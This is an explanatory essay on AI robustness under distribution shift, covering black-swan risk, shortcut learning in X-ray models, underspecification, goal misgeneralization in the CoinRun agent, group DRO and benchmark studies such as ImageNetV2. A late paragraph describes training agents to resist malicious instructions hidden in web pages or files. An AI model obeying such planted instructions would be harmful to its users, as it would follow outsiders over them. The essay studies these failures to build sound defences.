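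None of these signs is a black swan by Taleb's criteria, because Hendrycks and colleagues could list them. The signs belong to the long tail of situations, but the losses from misreading them are not heavy-tailed, because the number of people nearby normally limits the number of deaths. The 2021 paper uses "tail risk", "long tail event" and "black swan" almost interchangeably, so readers have to work out which problem each proposal would solve. Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, is closer to Taleb and describes black swans as "essentially unpredictable unknowns".

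Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that human-level robustness is not enough. They point out that the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 overwhelmed even large groups of people, and they expect future AI systems to work in more connected settings with more feedback loops. The argument is convincing for systems that run markets or supply chains. It is less relevant to recognizing stop signs, because an ordinary driver isn't fooled by a picture of one on a shirt, and a car that matched that driver would be a big improvement on the systems Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

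For research, they propose stress tests to find a system's breaking point. These would use extreme shifts that cause large drops in accuracy, rather than mild ones, and would include simulated events that are difficult even for people. They also suggest simulated worlds in which random shocks permanently change what happens next, or in which a system's own outputs change its surroundings. Some tests should check for "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant correctly uses a credit card but books a flight to the wrong place. Such tests can turn some black swans into grey ones, but passing them is little evidence of how a system would handle events the tests leave out.

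### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss the same day. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, created a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value. They use the crash to show that computer systems can cause extreme events as well as suffer from them.

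The loss was mostly temporary, so "wiped out" is too strong. A feedback loop does not require programs to behave abnormally, as "overreacted" suggests. Suppose ten funds each have a program that sells after the price falls by a set amount. The first sells after a fall of 2 points, the second after 4, and so on up to 20, and each sale lowers the price by another 2 points. If an outsider's sale lowers the price by 2 points, the first program sells, which triggers the next, and so on until the price has fallen 22 points. Every program has followed its rule, and testing any one of them alone would reveal no fault.

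Such a loop also produces distribution shift. Each program encounters prices that the others have just created, and historical data from a market with fewer programs may contain no similar prices. A crash of this kind could be a black swan for a designer who had tested only single programs, but after 2010 it was a grey swan because everybody in the business had seen it happen.

### Black swans in an unchanging world

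The crash fits a common view that black swans come from a changing environment. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that they can also occur in a world whose rules stay the same, if people misjudge how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of situations and actions, with a probability for what each action leads to and a reward or loss for taking it. Taking a particular action in a particular situation is a black swan if it meets two conditions:

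real reward − perceived reward < −C

0 < real probability < ε, but perceived probability = 0

C is large and ε is small. If an accident would cost 1,000 but a company thinks it would cost 10, the difference is −990, which meets the first condition for C = 500. To be a black swan, the accident must also be possible but very unlikely, and the company must treat it as impossible.

Their main example is the 2008 bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. They argue that over the final 72 hours only investors' perception changed, while the US government's figure for the bank's ability to absorb losses stayed at 11.7%. This is a poor example of an unchanging world, because a bank depends on its lenders' confidence, and losing that confidence changes its situation. A better example is the once-in-ten-million X-ray, which can appear in a clinic without any distribution shift.

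Lee and colleagues prove that misperception does not always lead to a bad choice. If someone chooses only once and each action has a fixed reward, the best action still looks best even when they have a distorted view of the rewards. They prove a similar result for worlds with only two situations. With three situations and two steps, a distorted view of the probabilities can change which plan looks best.

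They also show why more data may not help. As an agent gathers experience, its estimates settle on the world as it perceives it, which can differ from the real one. Suppose engineers label every strange sensor reading a "glitch" and delete it. After ten years, they will have a very precise estimate of zero for how often real hazards cause such readings.

Taleb would probably object to this kind of definition. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* says that an objective probabilistic model of black swans "defeats the purpose", because the idea is about incomplete information. The definition does let each observer have their own perceived probabilities and losses, but only someone who knows the real values can apply it. That makes it useful for proving theorems and analysing accidents afterwards, but a company can't use it to list its own black swans.

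### The robustness gap and antifragility

*Position* builds on this work but measures whole plans instead of single events. Its "robustness gap" is

Δ = V(π*) − V(π†)

A black swan event occurs when the plan that looks best in the agent's model has much less value in the real world than the best possible plan.

Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and can insure against it for 5. Its average loss without insurance is 10, so the best plan is to buy. If the firm thinks the loss is impossible, it won't buy, and its average loss will be 10 − 5 = 5 higher than under the best plan. If the possible loss were 1,000,000, the difference would be 9,995.

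Now suppose the possible loss is 1,000 again but insurance costs 15. Going without insurance is then the best plan on average, so the gap is zero, even though the firm still believes the loss is impossible. The loss would surprise the firm just as much, but it would not count as a black swan under the formula, so the definition is too narrow in this respect.

The formula is also too broad, because it can count ordinary errors in a model. The delivery firm that allowed 20 minutes for each stop when drivers needed 21 may have a large gap if late deliveries are expensive, but a slow stop is easy to imagine. *Position* partly addresses this in its footnotes. One limits "black swans" to catastrophes outside the system's model that get almost no probability or too little weight, and another accepts that the proposed methods also deal with routine shifts. Putting the limit into the formula would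 be better, for example by adding the two conditions from Lee and colleagues. Otherwise a team could correct many small errors and report progress on black swans.

*Position* also claims that black swans are inevitable in complex systems. Its supporting theorem shows that in any world with at least three situations and two steps, someone can construct a mistaken model that leads to a catastrophic plan. This proves that such mistakes are possible, but not that every developer will make one. The historical argument is stronger, because researchers have repeatedly found ways to make AI models fail that the field had considered unlikely or impractical, and it would be surprising if they had now found them all.

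The paper concludes that AI systems should be "antifragile", Taleb's word for things that improve when exposed to shocks. It calls a system antifragile if its average robustness gap falls over time, and fragile if the gap grows. If the gap is 10 in the first year, 6 in the second and 2 in the third, the running average falls from 10 to 8 to 6. To achieve this, developers would stress-test systems in simulations or at small scale, keep testing after release, replace fixed benchmarks with changing ones, and share failure reports in a public catalogue like the one for software vulnerabilities. Existing safeguards would stay in place so that the experiments do no serious harm.

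These are sensible practices, but the definition does not refer to shocks, so a team that improved its model by reading old accident reports would also count as antifragile. The gap is also difficult to measure, because the comparison must often be with the best model available, which may omit the same events. If losses are heavy-tailed, three good years may only mean that the large loss has not happened yet. *Position* acknowledges that feedback on catastrophes is sporadic and calls the design of antifragile methods an open problem.

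Lessons from shocks can also be too specific. Taleb recalls in his prologue that after the First World War, France built the Maginot Line along Germany's previous invasion route, and Hitler went around it. Developers who retrain a self-driving car on the exact scene of its last crash may make the same mistake.

### Preparing for events nobody imagined

It may seem pointless to ask engineers to prepare for something they can't imagine. In a follow-up post to the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and his coauthors write that it would be hard to argue that even a superintelligence could detect every black swan as soon as it began to emerge.

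Taleb replies that engineers don't need to predict the event, because they can measure how fragile their system is. They increase the stress and check whether the harm grows faster than the stress. Suppose two hospitals use AI to decide which patients to see first. With 10%, 20% and 30% more patients, waiting times rise by 5, 10 and 15 minutes at one hospital, and by 5, 20 and 80 minutes at the other. The second hospital is fragile to a surge of patients, whether the cause is a pandemic, a train crash or the closure of a nearby hospital.

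This works well for any kind of stress that engineers think to vary. It would not have revealed that a new disease looks unfamiliar to the software, since adding more of the usual patients does not test for that. Engineers can still limit the damage a system could do in such cases. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* compares an ordinary plane crash, which might kill 400 people, with an imaginary one that kills everyone who has ever flown. It recommends making the ordinary kind less frequent and reducing the size of the harm from the imaginary kind. It accepts risky decisions only when the possible loss is limited.

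## Why does a trained model fail when conditions change?

Training adjusts a model until its answers match the training data. Usually many different rules would match the data equally well, but they can give different answers once conditions change. Researchers did most of the key experiments between 2018 and 2022, on networks much smaller than today's. The accuracy figures are now out of date, but the networks were small enough for researchers to work out which rule a model had learned.

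### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on ordinary test data but fails on data that differ systematically, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned the positions. A rule based on shape would also have passed the ordinary test, as would a rule that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

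Photographs contain such shortcuts too. Most pictures of cows also show grass, so a network can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. One network labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more data does not remove these shortcuts, because cows mostly stand on grass in large collections as well.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested models on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking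 gives 1. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new patients from those two systems, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

The 0.931 overstated the model's performance even at the hospitals that supplied the training data. The model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined test was easier because about nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, while eight in ten of the other images came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using only the image's source, scored 0.861. The model was therefore about as good in Indiana as at Mount Sinai, and most of the apparent drop came from the inflated 0.931.

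A separate network could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

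To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. When both halves had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on patients from those two systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on patients from those two systems but only 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the shortcut, because the researchers changed only the rates. The Indiana scores are imprecise, however, because that collection had just 39 cases of pneumonia.

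A model trained on a single hospital's images can still learn shortcuts. One network could tell images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those of its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia rates differed between the two, so a model could use the department to help predict pneumonia. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and one type stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

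Some shortcuts would pass a test at another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model could learn to detect the tube rather than the collapsed lung itself. It would do well on test images of patients already being treated, but miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department.

Developers can also create a shortcut when they combine datasets. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many teams took their images of patients without Covid from a collection of images of children aged one to five, according to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy. If the Covid patients were adults, a model could score well by telling adults from children.

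### Underspecification

In the X-ray study the shortcut improved the test score, so any good training method would tend to find it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied cases where a sound rule and an unsound one score equally well. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a network starts from, then determine which model the developers get.

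An epidemic illustrates how models that fit the same data can make different forecasts. Early on, case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Values of β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data perfectly. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 5% with the second. Forecasters could not tell which forecast is right from more precise counts of early cases.

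In their main experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, varying only the random starting numbers. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model that had already learned from a much bigger collection. They then stress-tested the models on corrupted photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

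| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies were nearly tied on the ordinary test, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted images. On ObjectNet, the copies varied less in overall accuracy, but any two of them gave different answers for about half the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

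Random starting numbers explain the differences between copies much better than they explain the overall fall. Every ResNet copy did badly on pixelated images, so choosing the best of the 50 would have recovered only a few of the 56 points lost. D'Amour and colleagues consider their experiment a conservative check, because changing the starting numbers yields only some of the models that training could produce.

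They found similar variation in models meant for real use. Ten versions of an eye-disease detector performed much alike on images from familiar cameras, but differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But they varied more in how closely their gender associations for occupations matched the real share of women in those jobs, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7.

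Developers can deal with underspecification by training several versions of a model and choosing the one that does best on a relevant stress test, which doesn't necessarily lower ordinary accuracy. The pneumonia model's developers needed to change the data or the test instead, because a version that ignored the hospital would have scored lower on the combined test.

### Goal misgeneralization

A system that acts can also keep its skills while pursuing the wrong aim. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned as much as going for the coin. When the coin was elsewhere,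 the agent ran past it.

The reward was correct, so checking it for mistakes would not have revealed the problem. A test of running and jumping would not have either, which is a good reason for Ji and colleagues to include a system's objective in their definition of robustness.

To separate a wrong goal from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One is that the path came from an agent pursuing some reward, and the other is that it came from a mechanical rule with no goal. They call a failure goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and, on average,

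p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. For a path that got stuck after the starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

Their other experiments show that an agent can fail even when the new conditions contain only familiar objects. In one game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

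The word "goal" describes how these agents behave and may not correspond to anything inside them. One part of the CoinRun agent chose actions, and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so the two parts had learned different wrong aims. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. Letting the agent ask a supervisor for help improved its results, but when its internal state was used to decide when to ask, it asked only after making a mistake.

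An average score can hide this kind of failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent.

More varied training largely solved the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues made goal misgeneralization much rarer by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But both groups already knew which feature to vary.

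### A limit on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do in a new setting. For a model h that gives yes-or-no answers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ

Here S is the old setting (the source) and T is the new one (the target). The error in the new setting is at most the error in the old one, plus half a measured distance between the two distributions of inputs, plus the error of the best shared rule. That last term is

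λ = min over h′ of [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)]

where h′ can be any rule that this type of model is able to express. The best shared rule, h*, is the one with the lowest combined error in the two settings.

The distance is based on how much the disagreement between two rules changes from one setting to the other. Suppose two rules disagree on 3% of X-rays at hospital A and 13% at hospital B, and no other pair has a bigger gap. Half the distance is then 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the model is wrong on 5% of X-rays at A, and the best shared rule is wrong on 2% at A and 3% at B. The model's error at B is then at most 5 + 10 + (2 + 3) = 20%.

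The proof takes three steps:

- If h is wrong at B, then either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree. The error of h at B is therefore at most the error of h* at B plus their rate of disagreement there.
- Their disagreement at B is at most their disagreement at A plus half the distance.
- If they disagree at A, one of them is wrong. Their disagreement at A is therefore at most the sum of their errors there.

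Adding these together gives the limit.

The hospital can measure the model's error at A with an ordinary test. It can use unlabelled images to estimate the distance between A and B, by training a classifier to tell the two settings apart. But λ includes a rule's error at B, which nobody can measure without knowing the correct answers there. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) therefore both call this term "non-estimable".

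Suppose the two hospitals have the same mix of images, but their radiologists would label 20% of them differently. The distance between the two image distributions is then zero, but a model that is perfect at A will be wrong on 20% of images at B, and all of that error comes from λ. Hospital B could not detect the problem from unlabelled images, however many it collected.

The limit is also often too loose to be useful for large networks. If a network can distinguish Mount Sinai images from NIH images more than 99.9% of the time, half the distance is close to its maximum of 1, so the formula allows an error rate of 100%. Yet the score of Zech and colleagues' NIH-trained model fell only from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The theorem is more useful for showing what a guarantee would require than for predicting results.

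### Importance weighting

If developers know how the mix of cases will change, they can give more weight to the training cases that will become more common. Suppose 90% of the training images show patients under 60, but half the patients at the new hospital will be 60 or older. Each image of a younger patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each image of an older patient gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The table compares two possible models.

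| Model | Error, under 60 | Error, 60 and over | Unweighted average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 20% | 5.6% | 12% |
| B | 8% | 10% | 8.2% | 9% |

Ordinary training would choose model A, and weighted training would choose model B, which is better for the new hospital.

Giving one group's errors more weight works when the model has to trade them against another group's errors. A large network often does not have to, because it can fit every training image. Its training error is then zero for both groups, and multiplying zero by a weight changes nothing. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting had a significant effect early in training, but the effect faded as training went on. For most of the weights they tried, up to a ratio of 256 to 1, the results eventually became indistinguishable from those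 without weighting. Penalizing the size of the network's coefficients restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated these experiments and reached the same conclusion.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

Developers may know which groups of cases are at risk without knowing how common each will be. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, trains a model to do as well as possible on whichever group it handles worst:

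min over models θ of [ max over groups g of the average loss of θ on group g ]

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds using Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs they made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. In the training images, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. With ordinary training, a network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% for the combination of bird and background on which it did worst.

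Switching to group DRO did not reliably help at first. On a set of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. The networks had fitted nearly every training image, so even the worst group had almost no training error left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues then limited how closely the networks could fit the data, either by penalizing their coefficients much more strongly or by stopping training early. With the stronger penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds. Ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3%, because the network could no longer fit every image and lost accuracy on the smallest group.

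They also compared the methods after tuning each one. In their third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and a model can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting "contradicts".

| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 82.8% | 66.4% |
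| Extra weight on small groups | 95.1% | 88.0% | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Simple weighting achieved most of the improvement on Waterbirds but did slightly worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI. Group DRO helped on both, though it lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 1.4 on MultiNLI, which is worth accepting if the rare group matters.

The method needs a group label for every training image, so someone must already suspect that the background is a shortcut. It also protects only against new mixtures of the groups in the training data because, like the adversary in conditional value at risk, it can only make known cases more common, not add unknown ones.

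### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for training a model on data from several environments so that it would work in a new one. One approach looks for features that have the same relationship to the answer in every training environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) questioned whether the published comparisons were fair, because teams had used different networks and tuned them in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed, with seven image collections, and trained 45,900 networks on it.

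In tests by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data, reached 67.0% accuracy on settings left out of training. The eight specialised methods, including group DRO, scored between 65.5% and 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results they list, which cover four collections, probably because they used a larger network, more varied versions of each image and careful tuning. They did not rule out that a specialised method could do better.

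One of the seven collections, Colored MNIST, shows why the specialised methods struggled. It contains handwritten digits in two classes, and colour predicts the class well in two settings but is linked to the wrong class in the third. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) later found that 14 methods scored between 20% and 28% when the third setting was left out of training, compared with about 50% for guessing. The paper's own method reached 59.9%, so progress is possible when a method's assumptions suit the problem.

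The results also depended on which data Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used to choose each method's settings. With data from the training environments, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST and ordinary training scored 52.0%. With labelled data from the new environment, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%, respectively. Invariant risk minimization could find a better rule, but the researchers could not recognise it without labels from the new environment, which is how the problem with λ arises in practice.

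Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) argue in *Finding lost DG* that a method's success depends mostly on how it balances fit to the training data against model complexity. They recommend ordinary training with a penalty on complexity, tuned by leaving out one training setting at a time. On DomainBed, ordinary training scored 63.8% when tuned this way and 67.0% when tuned on held-out data from all the training settings. Most of the gap came from Colored MNIST, though, so it is weak evidence about how the two tuning methods compare on ordinary photographs.

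### Shortcuts in language models and agents

Current models learn from far broader data, but studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that they rely on shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on links between the grammatical form of a text and its subject. For example, if most geography questions in the training data follow one sentence pattern, a model may treat that pattern as a sign of geography and do worse when it appears in another subject. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative because the researchers could not confirm that these models had trained on the data containing the link. The study also did not test reasoning models.

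*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns and tested 15 models that take both images and text. Even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Extra training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, which suggests they had learned something more general than a list of exceptions. The training also lowered their overall performance.

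Shortcuts can make wrong answers harder to catch. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of misleading correlations and found that they undermine methods for detecting false statements by language models. Some of them look for low confidence, and others look for answers that change when someone repeats the question. If a model has learned to guess a person's nationality from their surname, it may confidently give the same wrong answer every time.

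Researchers have less direct evidence on underspecification in today's largest models, because repeating the full experiment by D'Amour and colleagues would mean training one from scratch dozens of times, at enormous cost. Developers can more easily repeat the final stages of training and compare the results.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that safety training itself had taught shortcuts to agents that work through a task in several steps. Developers train agents to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files. Earlier work had found that models with this training may react to superficial features, such as trigger words or the position of a piece of text. In multi-step agents, the training damaged basic abilities. Some agents failed at the first step, before reading any outside material that could contain an attack, and errors grew as the agents kept retrying. In the terms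 of Langosco and colleagues, this is a loss of capability rather than a wrong goal. Developers who add such training therefore need to test their agents again on ordinary tasks, as well as against attacks.

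## Does a higher benchmark score mean a more robust model?

Models with higher benchmark accuracy are also more accurate under many kinds of distribution shift, and researchers can often predict by how much. But nearly all models do worse than they did on the benchmark, and under some shifts a benchmark score predicts almost nothing about a model's accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers have tested thousands of them on the same sets of images.

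### ImageNetV2

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so high scores might have reflected those particular images rather than general ability. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original procedure to build a new test set, ImageNetV2. They took photographs from Flickr, the original source, from about the same period, and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. They then ran models from the previous decade on 10,000 of these images.

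Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking barely changed. AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and came 64th on both tests. A straight line summarises the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model that scores 70% on the original test should score 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% should score 68.6%. A 10-point gain on the original test therefore corresponds to an 11.1-point gain on the new one. If years of tuning had merely fitted models to the original images, newer models would have gained less on the new test than on the original. Recht and colleagues concede that they would not have detected overfitting that lowers every model's score on the new test by the same amount.

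Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. For each image, they recorded the share of workers who had selected it as an example of its category. The average share was 73% in the main test set, close to the 71% they measured for the original images. When they used only the most often selected images, which had an average share of 93%, models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. The selection rule alone moved accuracy by 14 points, even though all these images came from the same source and had correct labels.

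Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of how a straight line could arise. Each classifier has a skill, s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. Suppose the new images are harder by an amount that lowers the value in brackets by 0.35 for every classifier. A classifier at 95% then falls to 90%, one at 80% falls to 69%, and one at 60% falls to 46%. The order stays the same, and better classifiers lose less.

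### Accuracy on the line

A repeated test set is a very mild shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger shifts in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods such as nearest neighbours to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, after converting both to standard deviations. The table shows how closely the models followed a straight line, with an R² of 1 meaning they all lie exactly on it.

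| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories) | Repeated test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks already trained on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 0.536 |
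| CIFAR-10 | Random noise, equal in all directions | 0.44 |

The satellite and wildlife images come from WILDS, a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications. The satellite result is especially useful because it covers both later years and the region where a model does worst. On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images from the same distribution changed its accuracy but left it on the same line.

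Accuracy after the shift was often well below accuracy before it, but the relationship between the two was linear, so a developer who knew the line could have forecast the loss. Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, which puts an upper limit on how much worse a model can do in a new setting, does not predict this linear relationship.

### Effective robustness

Since better models usually do better under shift anyway, a higher score on shifted data does not show that a method for improving robustness has worked. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the score that ordinary accuracy predicts. They call the remainder effective robustness:

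ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the line fitted to standard models. The table applies this to three invented models, using the ImageNetV2 formula for β.

| Model | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 63.5% | 57.5% | +6.0 |
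| B | 80% | 69.1% | 68.6% | +0.5 |
| C | 60% | 50.4% | 46.4% | +4.0 |

Model A loses much less accuracy than expected from its ordinary score, but model B is still more accurate on the shifted images, so B is the better choice for those images. If C was made by applying a robustness method to B, the method raised effective robustness but lowered accuracy on the shifted test by 18.7 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes. They found real cases like C. On video frames, networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for one common network design this training lowered accuracy under shift by 8.5 points on average.

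"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and found that most methods for improving robustness did little to help models handle natural shifts, meaning new photographs rather than digitally altered ones. Effective robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A developer who tests a model on photographs with artificial snow therefore learns little about how it will handle new photographs.

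Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. At best, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness. Training on a random half or quarter of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, which suggests that more images of the same kind would not have helped.

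### CLIP and the diversity of training data

A much larger improvement came from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million images from the web to match each image with its accompanying text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. It can therefore classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labelled images, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on seven natural distribution shifts.

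CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of images, the choice of images, the use of text in training, the use of text descriptions at test time, and the training objective. To isolate the effect of text in training, they recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained some networks on the captions and others on ordinary labels, using the same photographs. Both followed roughly the same line, so captions alone had not made the networks more robust.

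They also ran the reverse experiment, using about 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP-style training was known to improve robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it (trained it further for a specific task) with labels found by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two models had similar effective robustness.

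Fang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse set of training images was the main cause. Their experiments are strong evidence that the choice of images matters, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because the collections they compared also differ in other ways. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers gather a wide range of images without paying people to label them.

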